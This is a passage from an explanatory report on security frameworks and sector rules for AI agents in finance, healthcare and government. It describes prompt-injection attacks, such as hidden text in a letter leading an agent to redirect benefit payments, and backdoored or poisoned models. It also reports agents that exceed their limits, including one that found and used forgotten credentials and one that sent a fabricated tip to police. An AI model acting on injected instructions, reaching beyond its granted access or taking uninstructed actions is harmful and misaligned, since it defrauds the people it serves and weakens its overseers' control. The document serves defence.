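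The public cases can't show what share of incidents each of the three causes accounts for. An outsider who steals data may announce it to demand a ransom, and breach laws often require the victim to notify people. But when an agent makes a mistake inside a company and someone fixes it the same day, few people outside the company will hear about it. Attacks could therefore make up most of the public record even if mistakes were far more common.

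The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a requirement. A reporting law would reveal more of the incidents that organisations discover and now keep to themselves. It would not have helped with the Medicare breach during the weeks when neither OpenAI nor Services Australia knew about it.

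## What the general security frameworks cover and omit

Access tokens with narrower permissions, a repaired server and earlier detection would have limited much of the harm in the Amazon Q, Drift, PocketOS and Medicare cases. Cybersecurity agencies, standards bodies and companies have now published frameworks that apply such decades-old security advice to large models and agents, and add some new advice. These frameworks address organisations in any sector, and none is law. Each covers some stages of the lifecycle better than others, so a hospital could follow one faithfully and still have no plan for a poisoned model or a retired agent.

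### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate published its guidance on AI agents in May 2026 with five other agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The six agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented case. The last column of the table lists recommendations from elsewhere in the guidance that would help.

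| Risk | The agencies' example | Recommendations that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An attacker uses a procurement agent's broad access to approve payments | Access limited to the task; human approval for costly actions |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on old approvals after an attacker compromises its scheduling add-on | A fresh check of each request; separation from the billing and refund agents |
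| Behaviour | An update agent deletes firewall logs because an insider asked it to | No write access to logs; human review of requests to delete them |
| Structural | Agents accept each other's errors as true until one picks a malicious tool | A list of approved tools; limits on resource use |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment and nobody can tell which one caused the error | A single audit log of exchanges between agents |

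These categories overlap. The procurement case illustrates privilege, but it also involves a structural weakness, because other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust whatever it does. It creates an accountability problem too, because the logs look legitimate.

The agencies' recommendations would not all help equally in the procurement case. They want a central service to verify identity and authorisation for every request, instead of only at start-up. That check would let the attacker's payment through, because the agent has permission to approve payments. It would help only if the permission were narrow enough to exclude the attacker's request. The agencies also suggest separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. This would help more, because the agent exposed to a compromised tool need not be the one that can approve payments.

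The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but the agencies don't rank them. A large bank can assign a team to work through them, but a small benefits office gets little help in deciding what to do first. The emphasis on least privilege throughout the guidance suggests that this is a reasonable place to start.

The agencies' guidance includes testing at several stages, including red-teaming before deployment and regular attempts to bypass the safeguards afterwards. Yet the agencies concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This fits the experiments in which adaptive attackers broke defences that had scored well. An organisation whose agent passes a test should therefore continue cautiously and not take the result as permission to widen the agent's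 access.

### Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks

Besides recommending controls, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They advise against ever granting an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary, since a benefits office, for example, might do better to eliminate a form than to have an agent process it.

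Taken literally, this advice rules out many of the uses that institutions want most. A hospital assistant that only drafts notes may be fairly low-risk, because a clinician can correct each draft, but it processes sensitive consultations. A bank's fraud agent reads customers' payments, and an agent that helps with benefit claims reads details of income and health. Some software work qualifies, such as fixing bugs in a public project on a machine without secrets, but the same agent on a developer's usual machine might have access to production keys.

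The surveys can't show how many institutions already ignore the advice, because their questions mostly cover autonomy, not the sensitivity of the data. The Bank of England's survey suggests that British financial firms are cautious about what agents may do, but many of their agents could still be reading confidential records.

The agencies give no threshold for "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". They also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring both agreement among several agents and human approval, which would be unnecessary if everyone followed the advice to keep to low-risk work. The most sensible reading is that organisations should begin with low-risk work. The agencies recommend increasing access and autonomy in phases, and say their caution is appropriate until standards and evaluation methods mature. On that reading, a hospital would need evidence from its own use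 before letting a drafting assistant enter orders.

US officials at an October 2026 conference discussed how to use agents safely in sensitive work, rather than whether to avoid it. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, says he wouldn't want to give an agent his own privileges. He doubts that agencies can keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support, and would rely more on restricted access and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection insists that a human always has to be in the loop. Each position suits some actions better than others. A person can reasonably approve every change to a traveller's watchlist entry, but not every search an agent makes while preparing that change.

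### NIST's drafts and their status

NIST has several cross-sector projects on AI security, and much of what it has published is preliminary. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

In August 2025, NIST also proposed a set of control overlays for AI. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems, and adapts them to one kind of system. Two of the overlays concern agents, one for single agents and one for several agents working together. The separation is useful because a group of agents can pass on errors and excessive rights in ways that a single agent can't. Organisations were still asking NIST for agent-specific overlays in March 2026, according to *Securing AI Agent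 Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a think-tank summary of comments to the institute.

Work on agent identity has moved faster. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST published this concept paper as a draft in February and took comments until April. The proposed scope leaves out two common situations:

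- The project doesn't cover outside agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. A bank whose customers send their own agents to its website would therefore have to look elsewhere.
- It also excludes systems that only retrieve documents or only run a language model, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports. A hospital chatbot that answers questions from a library of guidelines would be out of scope, although a poisoned document could still mislead it.

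NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, drew on the comments to describe familiar mistakes that organisations are repeating with agents, such as sharing a person's credentials with an agent, issuing keys that never expire, and running agents under a local user account. The post notes that a static key doesn't prove who is using it, since anyone with a copy can present it. It also warns that an agent with strictly limited rights may find and use forgotten credentials, as the agent at PocketOS did.

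In October, NIST followed with ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these tenets, each agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should leave a record that it can't alter.

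The tenets describe a goal rather than a finished standard. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. NIST plans laboratory demonstrations, then a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. Until the guide appears, a buyer can learn little from a supplier's claim to follow the tenets unless the supplier explains how its product meets each one.

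### A delegated request, step by step

The benefits-office attack described earlier gives a good test of these ideas. A stranger's letter contained an instruction to change the bank account on someone else's claim, and the benefits system accepted the change because the agent was using the caseworker's access. Suppose the office redesigns the agent, and another letter arrives about claim 4417:

1. The office registers the agent under its own identity. The agent may read letters and change payment details, but it can't open or close claims.
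2. A caseworker matches the letter to claim 4417 and asks the agent to deal with it. The caseworker herself may change any claim in the region.
3. An authorisation service, which is separate from the model, issues a token that names both the agent and the caseworker. The token permits one change to the payment details of claim 4417 and expires after ten minutes.
4. The agent reads the letter. Because of hidden text in it, the model generates a call to change the bank account on claim 9020.
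5. A policy service, which is ordinary program code, compares the call with the token and refuses it because the claim numbers don't match.
6. The log records the refused call with the names of the agent and the caseworker.

The separate identity lets the office shut off the agent without locking out the caseworker, and tell the agent's actions apart from hers. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends this arrangement in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). When an agent works for one person, he wants each request to carry both identities, so the agent can do only what both it and the person are allowed to do.

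That rule alone wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the caseworker is allowed to change claim 9020 and the agent is allowed to change payment details. The attack fails because the token covers only one claim and the policy service enforces that limit without consulting the model. Biometric Update explains that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions, which always give the same answer to the same request under the same rules.

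The source of the claim number also matters. If the model reads the number from the letter and requests its own token, the attacker can get it a token for claim 9020 just by writing that number in the letter. The caseworker therefore has to choose the claim, or the office needs a reference that the sender can't change, such as a barcode linked to a claim in its own records.

The ten-minute limit protects against token theft, because a stolen token soon becomes useless. It does little against an injected instruction, which can take effect within seconds. Thakker would also tie the token to the machine that requested it. He warns that this protection can be illusory if the agent's environment also holds a refresh token, which can obtain new tokens after the old one expires.

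Some organisations keep credentials away from the agent by using a proxy, a program that adds them to outgoing requests. The agent can't leak a password this way because it never sees one. But if the proxy adds the credential to every request, it becomes a confused deputy itself. In the benefits office, such a proxy would have authorised the change to claim 9020.

The redesign limits the effect of a hostile letter to one claim, but the system can still pay a fraudster. Suppose the letter about claim 4417 is forged and asks for payments to go to the forger's account. The caseworker has chosen the right claim, the token matches, and the policy service approves the change. The office still has to confirm the new account with the claimant by some other route.

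The design also makes some approval prompts unnecessary, because the caseworker authorised a specific change when she made the request. In *Back to the Future*, NIST compares constant prompts to an attack in which criminals send login notifications until the victim approves one. As an alternative, it mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves the planned actions in advance. This works best for predictable tasks. An agent investigating a complicated fraud may be unable to list the records it needs until it has read the first few.

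### When the agent is the source of the incident

Identity controls limit what an agent can do, but an organisation also needs to know how to respond when an agent does something it shouldn't. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or evaluate agents. The publication's title uses "super intelligence" (SI), which US federal agencies have used in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order in September 2026, regardless of how capable a system is.

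The practices followed the Five Eyes guidance, which CISA and the NSA had helped write five months earlier. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's account in National Law Review, overlooks that guidance when it calls the practices the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents. The practices' more original contribution is to define an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Such an incident originates in the AI system itself, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a system or the data it holds.

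"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The three agencies therefore exclude actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor. Applied to the cases described earlier, the definition gives these results:

| Case | Who directed the harmful action | Likely classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q | An attacker | Cybersecurity incident |
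| Salesloft Drift | Attackers, without using the agent | Cybersecurity incident |
| PocketOS | Nobody | Control incident, and arguably a cybersecurity incident |
| Medicare portal | Nobody | Control incident for OpenAI; cybersecurity incident for Services Australia |
| Letter to the benefits office | An attacker | Cybersecurity incident |

A control incident can happen without a break-in. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outsiders and the control of physical equipment. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* mentions a possible real case, in which one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and nobody noticed for 72 days.

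The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but an institution often won't know the cause when an incident begins. If a hospital agent deletes an allergy from a patient's record, staff may not know at first whether a planted instruction led to the deletion. In either case, they should stop the agent, revoke its credentials and preserve the evidence before classifying the incident, because waiting could lose them evidence and valuable time.

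The ten practices fall into five groups: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Developers should design their controls to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They should place canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes outside its boundary, and test their own monitors by attacking them. The output that a monitoring model reads may contain an attack on that model.

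The three agencies recommend automatically stopping the affected runs after an incident and pausing similar agents. Investigators should keep rejected tool calls as well as successful ones, since rejected calls can show what an agent was trying to do. If they use AI to check the facts, at least some of it should come from a different model family. Before restarting, the team should test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the sequence of actions. If the incident happened during training, the recovery shouldn't reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it.

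A bank can adopt only some of this. It can keep its own logs, revoke tokens and pause other agents built on the same model, but it can't preserve or inspect the supplier's weights unless the contract provides for it. National Law Review points out that institutions also have to reconcile keeping detailed evidence with their privacy and data-minimisation duties. A hospital's agent logs may contain large parts of its patient records, so the hospital should decide beforehand how long to keep them and who may read them.

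A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the practices serve AI developers better than the organisations their agents might harm. He counts roughly 30 disclosures by four developers between July and October 2026, and says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. His own tally is over 80, but he doesn't give enough detail to check it. He also objects that the monitoring practice lists the model, harness, host and network, but not the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

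That last criticism is the most useful to a buyer, even though it comes from someone who sells security services. When a supplier hosts an agent, the record of its steps may stay with the supplier. The bank's own payment system still records which identity requested a payment, and the agent can't edit that record without access to it. The exclusion of prompt injection is less serious, because ordinary incident guidance already covers attacks. An institution just needs a response plan that covers both kinds of incident.

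### What each framework asks for by stage

Three other frameworks cover similar topics. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the top ten risks in agentic applications, including hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and poisoned memory. ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard for securing AI models and systems. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) lists 15 risks and separates the duties of organisations that create models from those of organisations that use them.

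The table compares the frameworks' main emphasis at each lifecycle stage. A gap means that the stage isn't a distinct concern in the document, though the document may still contain relevant guidance.

| Stage | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NIST tenets and the October incident practices | OWASP agentic list | ETSI EN 304 223 | Google SAIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Poisoning mentioned as a risk | No distinct requirement | No distinct risk | Records of data and its sources | Poisoned or unauthorised data |
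| Training and testing | Adversarial training, red-teaming | Containing and monitoring agents under test | No distinct risk | Security testing before release | Testing by simulated attackers |
| Distribution | Trusted components, bills of materials | Verified copies when rebuilding after an incident | Compromised suppliers and components | Supply-chain security | Tampering with models or code |
| Deployment | Phased access, isolation | Separate identity, minimal rights | Abused identities and privileges | Secure infrastructure, information for users | Insecure connected components |
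| Operation | Check of each request, human approval, monitoring | Temporary rights, protected logs | Hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory | Updates and monitoring | Prompt injection, harmful actions by agents |
| Incident response | Containment, rollback | Evidence, shutdown, recovery, reporting | Risk list, not a response plan | Incident and recovery plans | Incident response as a general control |
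| Retirement | No section, but expiring credentials help | Revocable access | No distinct risk | Disposal of data and models | No distinct stage |

Nearly all the frameworks focus most on operation, understandably, because that is when an agent can pay the wrong person or delete a record. SafeHarness would also fit almost entirely in the table's operation row. The frameworks give less attention to training data. The Five Eyes guidance mentions that poisoned data can make an agent misbehave, but its recommendations concentrate on building and running the agent. The omission of training data from OWASP's agentic list matters less than the table might suggest, because OWASP's separate list for large-model applications includes poisoned data and models, though an institution that used only the agentic list would still miss them.

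Retirement is the most weakly covered stage overall. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents, comparing it regularly with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. If staff remove a retired agent from the registry, its credentials should stop working, but its memory and the copies of its model remain. The method also fails if nobody updates the registry. ETSI's standard and guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, do cover disposal. Batzolis and colleagues credit both with covering the whole lifecycle but find them too general to guide a security analysis of each stage.

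### Early decisions and later evidence

Batzolis and colleagues divide the lifecycle much more finely, into 32 stages: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the application. They start a new stage where the possible attackers, the exposed material or the means of access change enough to need separate analysis.

Batzolis and colleagues, for example, treat retirement as a separate stage. Its risks include old keys, data left in the weights, and reuse of the model's name. If a developer withdraws a model from a public repository, an attacker may be able to claim its old name. A hospital whose software downloads the model by name could then receive the attacker's version.

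They also identify three handoffs, points where responsibility passes from one group to another:

| Responsibility passes from | To | Records or duties involved | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data team | Model developers | Sources, consent, bias assessments, summaries of training data | No outside body checks that the records are complete before training |
| Model developers | Distributors | Technical documentation, model cards, declarations of conformity | Missing records cause problems for everyone later in the chain |
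| Model provider | Institution deploying the model | Human oversight, logging and telling users that they are dealing with AI | The institution rarely sees the earlier decisions |

Batzolis and colleagues mapped three governance documents onto the lifecycle: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They classified each provision as either shaping a decision, such as which data to use, or producing evidence, such as a log or a report. Of the 11 provisions they assigned to the data and model stages, 10 shape decisions. All 22 assigned to later stages produce evidence.

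Their count doesn't quite match their discussion. They place the EU's provisions on training data summaries and adversarial testing for general-purpose models in the early stages, but later describe the provisions for such models as producing evidence. At most nine of the 11 would then shape decisions, though the contrast with 22 out of 22 would still be large.

The classification of the later provisions is more doubtful. It counts human oversight as producing evidence, but an oversight rule can also determine whether anyone can stop an agent before it acts. Rules on releasing a system and treating its risks can also change decisions. The general pattern is plausible, because developers choose the training data long before a buyer starts keeping logs, but "all 22" overstates how consistent the pattern is.

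Good paperwork can falsely reassure a hospital or bank that buys its model. Suppose a bank buys a model with a backdoor that changes account numbers when a particular phrase appears. The bank assigns a supervisor, logs every action and tells customers they're dealing with AI. It might satisfy every duty at its own stage of the lifecycle while the agent misdirects payments. The logs would help investigators trace the money, but they wouldn't have kept the backdoor out.

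The bank can't redo the developer's early decisions, but it can ask about them before signing a contract. It could require the sources of the training data, the results of adversarial tests, signed model files, and notice before updates. Some suppliers won't know or won't say. The bank can then choose another model or give this one narrower permissions. It should restrict payments in any case, since even complete records can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

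A hospital that trains a purchased model further on its own patient records makes some of the early decisions itself, including which records to use and who checks them. It can no longer treat those decisions as the supplier's responsibility.

Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping is interpretive and that other analysts might assign broad provisions to different stages. They also say that they derived the stages from published literature and haven't tested whether using them prevents attacks or finds more weaknesses. Three incidents in the paper illustrate the stages but don't validate them. A further study is meant to map known security problems onto the model.

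The framework would also be a lot to manage, because it has 53 units (the 32 stages, 12 operational functions and nine governance categories). A bank that assessed every unit separately for each of its 40 agents would have to complete 2,120 assessments, although agents that share a model could share many of them. Batzolis and colleagues suggest adopting the framework gradually, starting with the four broad layers and the three handoffs. That is probably enough for most buyers at first, because they can use the handoffs to work out which questions to ask their suppliers.

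### Extending the old frameworks or writing new ones

NIST asked in 2026 whether its existing frameworks needed additions for agents, and received more than 80 substantive comments in March. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position was to extend the existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations wanted agent-specific additions to NIST's current documents instead of a parallel framework. AWS similarly argues on its security blog that the full range of traditional controls still applies, because an agent combines ordinary software with a model and tools.

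This makes practical sense because banks and public agencies already have staff, audits and contracts built around existing frameworks. A separate framework for agents could duplicate that work and leave two teams each assuming the other had checked the payment system. The worked example above also relied mostly on established ideas, including tokens, access policies and logs.

But many commenters also argued that agents differ from both ordinary software and chatbots because they combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority and lasting memory with the ability to take a series of actions at machine speed. Several wanted at least one deterministic control outside the model. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that the existing definition of a security incident doesn't fit well when an authorised agent causes harm. The October practices have since added a separate definition for such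 cases, at least during training and evaluation.

Commenters on the post *Back to the Future* raised a harder objection. One argued that identity management can't simply be extended to agents, because permissions control what an agent can reach but not how it uses that access. Another pointed out that every authorisation can be valid while the agent drifts from the task that justified it. A third, from a company developing its own cryptographic identifiers, called for a new architecture. That company has a commercial interest in the answer, but so do large cloud providers whose products already follow the existing frameworks.

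The two sides overlap in practice. Those who want to extend existing frameworks still ask for new controls, and those who stress how agents differ still rely on least privilege and logging. They disagree mainly about whether existing categories can describe what went wrong. An access rule can specify that an agent may change claim 4417, but it is harder to write one that allows the change when the caseworker requests it and not when a sentence in a letter prompts it. CaMeL's labels are meant to capture that difference, which ordinary identity standards weren't designed to do. The sensible course is to extend the existing frameworks for credentials, suppliers and patching, and to write new requirements for tracking which content influenced an action.

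The choice will also affect competition. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several companies are promoting their own designs for agent identity, and the one NIST adopts could become the default that everyone else has to support. One association of app developers worried that guidance written with the largest companies in mind would shut out small firms. A small supplier of hospital software, for instance, might not be able to afford the infrastructure that a large cloud provider already has.

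A voluntary framework may still have force in practice. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and insurers and government purchasers to copy it into their requirements. National Law Review makes the same prediction about the October incident practices. If they are right, a hospital that ignored such a standard might have to justify that decision after a breach, even though no law required it to comply.

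## What the rules of each sector add

Regulators require banks, hospitals and public agencies to take some security measures, but few of the rules mention agents. Most set duties according to the type of organisation, product or use, not what a program has permission to do. A hospital agent that can open a million records may therefore face fewer specific security rules than a program that reads one type of scan.

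### Treasury's framework for financial firms

The most detailed guidance for finance is the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, a non-binding adaptation of NIST's general AI framework that the US Treasury released in February 2026. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, it should help firms of any size manage risks across the AI lifecycle. *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, predicts that examiners, auditors and contract negotiators will still use the framework as a reference.

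A firm starts with a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption, and the stage determines how many of the framework's 230 control objectives apply. A firm at the first stage has 21 to consider and a firm at the last stage has all 230, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). KPMG contributed to the framework and sells help with applying it.

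This spares small firms a lot of work, but it assigns one stage to the whole firm even though the risk comes from particular agents. Suppose a credit union's only AI is an agent, bought from a supplier, that can refund card payments. Many of its answers to the questionnaire would point to an early stage, so it could defer controls that the agent needs. The questionnaire does ask about sensitive data and outside suppliers, so a careful respondent might notice the mismatch. The credit union would do better to choose objectives based on what the agent can do, and to document its reasons.

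The framework is more useful on suppliers. As ZwillGen explains, it calls for an inventory that includes AI inside purchased products and unapproved "shadow" systems. It also envisages contracts that require suppliers to disclose their subcontractors. A broker with such a contract would have been more likely to learn that a supplier used Drift.

### What US bank supervisors ask about agents

When the federal bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, calls both "novel and rapidly evolving" in its bulletin. Davis Polk (2026) notes that the regulators promised to request information on these systems "in the near future". The revision also replaced older guidance that Treasury's framework had used as a reference two months earlier.

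By October, regulators were asking banks about agents directly. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes written and spoken questions from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The agencies asked what limits banks place on agents, what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, how banks monitor and approve agents' actions, whether banks can audit agents' decisions, and how a bank would shut an agent down. The regulators were still gathering information and hadn't told banks what to do.

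On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that gives a better indication of what it wants. The framework applies to everyday uses such as payments, credit decisions and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners should judge a system mainly by the possible consequences of its actions, its autonomy and how well people oversee it. An agent that can start customer transactions may therefore need stronger controls than a more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe adds that a single validation before launch may not be enough, because an update or a new prompt can change how a system behaves.

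Banks should also consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains. The log in the benefits-office attack would not be enough, because it showed only whose credential the agent used.

The OCC's framework imposes no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, because an examiner who gets a poor answer could raise the problem under existing rules on operational risk or suppliers.

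Another US proposal would loosen supervision. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC want to replace their 2023 guidance on suppliers. They proposed the new text with the credit union regulator and took comments until 16 November. A bank could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026). Failing to follow the guidance wouldn't in itself lead to supervisory action. This flexibility makes sense for a building maintenance contract, but it leaves a lot to the bank's judgement when a supplier's agent can access customer accounts.

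None of this guidance deals well with customers' own agents. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* mentions lawmakers' concern about reports of third-party agents taking unauthorised actions in consumers' bank accounts. If a customer gives one of these agents their login, the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer, and the bank's rules for its own agents won't apply.

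### DORA and the European supervisors

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding law and has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and control their suppliers. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts. For services that support critical or important functions, they must also have audit rights in the contract and a plan for leaving the supplier. This plan is especially useful for hosted agents, because the firm may need the supplier to return or delete years of customer data.

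DORA covers an agent supplied as an online service in the same way as other hosted software. But it doesn't explicitly require the agent to have its own identity or a person to approve the agent's payments. Firms have to work out from general duties, such as access control, whether they need these measures.

ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a July statement by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, suggests measures such as least privilege, access granted only when needed, and inventories that list AI components. Its annex expressly adds no requirements. The authorities also oversee critical technology suppliers directly and expect to cover AI-related threats in their 2027 examinations. They may be able to get answers from a large cloud provider that a small bank could not.

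The European Central Bank (ECB) took a firmer line in July, when it gave the largest euro area banks until 31 October to submit action plans. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) mainly discusses attackers who use AI, not the banks' own agents, but many of her recommendations help with both, including least privilege, comprehensive logging and continuous checks on service accounts. She also reminds banks that they remain fully accountable for outsourced technology and should assume that attackers will get past the perimeter.

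Khaleej Times reports that supervisors were also asking euro area banks to map their own and their suppliers' use of AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them. One source said significant gaps remained at some firms. In Britain, supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to consider recovery systems entirely separate from their main technology, but planned no new requirements.

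### Patient records under HIPAA

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle records for them to protect electronic patient records. The rule long predates agents, but it requires a hospital to limit access to the "persons or software programs" that have been granted rights, which plainly includes agents. The hospital must also analyse its risks, record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data, and have procedures for disposing of that data. If an outside company runs the agent, the hospital needs a contract that requires the company to protect the records.

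The HIPAA Security Rule leaves hospitals a lot of discretion. Encryption, for example, is an "addressable" measure, so a hospital can use an alternative if it documents why encryption isn't reasonable. In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed removing most of this flexibility. The revised rule would require encryption and multi-factor authentication with limited exceptions, a technology inventory updated at least once a year, and procedures to restore critical systems within 72 hours. Hospitals don't have to comply with the proposal unless HHS finalizes it.

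The revision would make stolen passwords and lost laptops less dangerous, but it would do little about indirect prompt injection, because an authenticated agent on an encrypted connection can follow an outsider's instructions. Hospitals would still have to limit what each agent can change.

Voluntary guidance may help with these more specific problems. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the US government, announced AI security guides for 2026 on staff education, cyber defence, governance, secure medical devices and suppliers.

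### When an agent is a medical device

US law adds stricter security duties for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Since 2023, a manufacturer seeking approval for such a device has had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. FDA guidance explains what evidence to submit and recommends telling users how to remove sensitive data when they retire the device.

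Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on whether it is intended for uses such as diagnosing or treating disease. An agent that only books appointments or handles bills is not one, even if it can read many records. The law also excludes software that gives a clinician recommendations, if it doesn't analyse medical images and the clinician can independently review the reasons for each recommendation.

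The exclusion gets harder to apply as an agent does more of the work itself. A documentation assistant that drafts a note for a doctor to sign is probably not a device if that is all the manufacturer intends it to do. An agent that chooses a dose and enters the order without review probably couldn't rely on the exclusion for recommendations, because no clinician can check its reasons first. Software that looks for cancer in a scan is generally a device even if a radiologist reviews every result.

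A hospital can therefore buy an agent that no device regulator has examined and give it access to all the hospital's records. HIPAA still applies to those records, but nobody has to test beforehand whether a malicious referral letter can mislead the agent. When an agent does count as a medical device, these security duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, and the hospital still chooses what the agent's credentials can open.

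### Federal agencies and Australia's addendum

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI to federal agencies in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Most of its requirements apply to "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their effects, monitor them and provide human oversight. If a system doesn't meet these minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it.

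M-25-22, which covers buying AI, directs agencies to protect their data in contracts and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. A supplier can't use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. These terms restrict what enters the supplier's training data at the start of the lifecycle and make it easier for the agency to leave the supplier at the end.

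The two memoranda don't bind the states and counties that run many US benefit programmes, so an AI agent used by a county caseworker could fall outside both.

FedRAMP is the US programme for assessing the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. Once a service has an authorisation, other agencies can reuse the assessment. The assessment covers the provider's controls, such as encryption and monitoring, but doesn't determine which case files an agency's agent may change. An agency could connect an authorised model to its benefits system with too many permissions, and the FedRAMP assessment of the service would still be valid.

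Australia has rules written specifically for agents. An addendum to the government's AI technical standard, published by the Digital Transformation Agency, states what agencies "must" and "should" do. In designing a system, an agency must:

- give each agent a unique identity and only the access it needs;
- prevent agents from assigning themselves more access;
- set minimum technical requirements for kill switches;
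- make the agents' fail-safes and self-correction mechanisms auditable.

Approval for high-impact tools is only a "should", as is designing decisions so that an agent can't bypass an approval. Ranking these below a unique identity is hard to justify, because an approval could prevent a wrong payment, while an identity helps investigators trace it afterwards. An agency that uses agents for payments or case decisions would be wise to treat both recommendations as mandatory.

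The addendum supplements the main standard, which covers every stage from design to decommissioning. It applies to agents that agencies build or use themselves, so it wouldn't have applied to the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal.

### Software makers

NIST's SP 800-218A (2024) adds practices for AI to its general guide to secure software development. It covers the early stages of the lifecycle unusually well. For example, developers should check training and fine-tuning data for poisoning before using it, and protect model weights from tampering. The document is voluntary and excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, so a team building a coding agent would get no guidance from it on which keys the agent should have on a developer's machine.

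The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds companies that place software or connected devices on the EU market, along with importers and distributors. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, including secure default settings, security updates and a way for users to permanently delete their data. Duties to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of one.

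Under the act, an incident is severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product, and the manufacturer must tell affected users as well as the authorities. A supplier that today discovered an update like the one in the Amazon Q case would have to report it by a legal deadline, rather than deciding for itself how long to investigate first.

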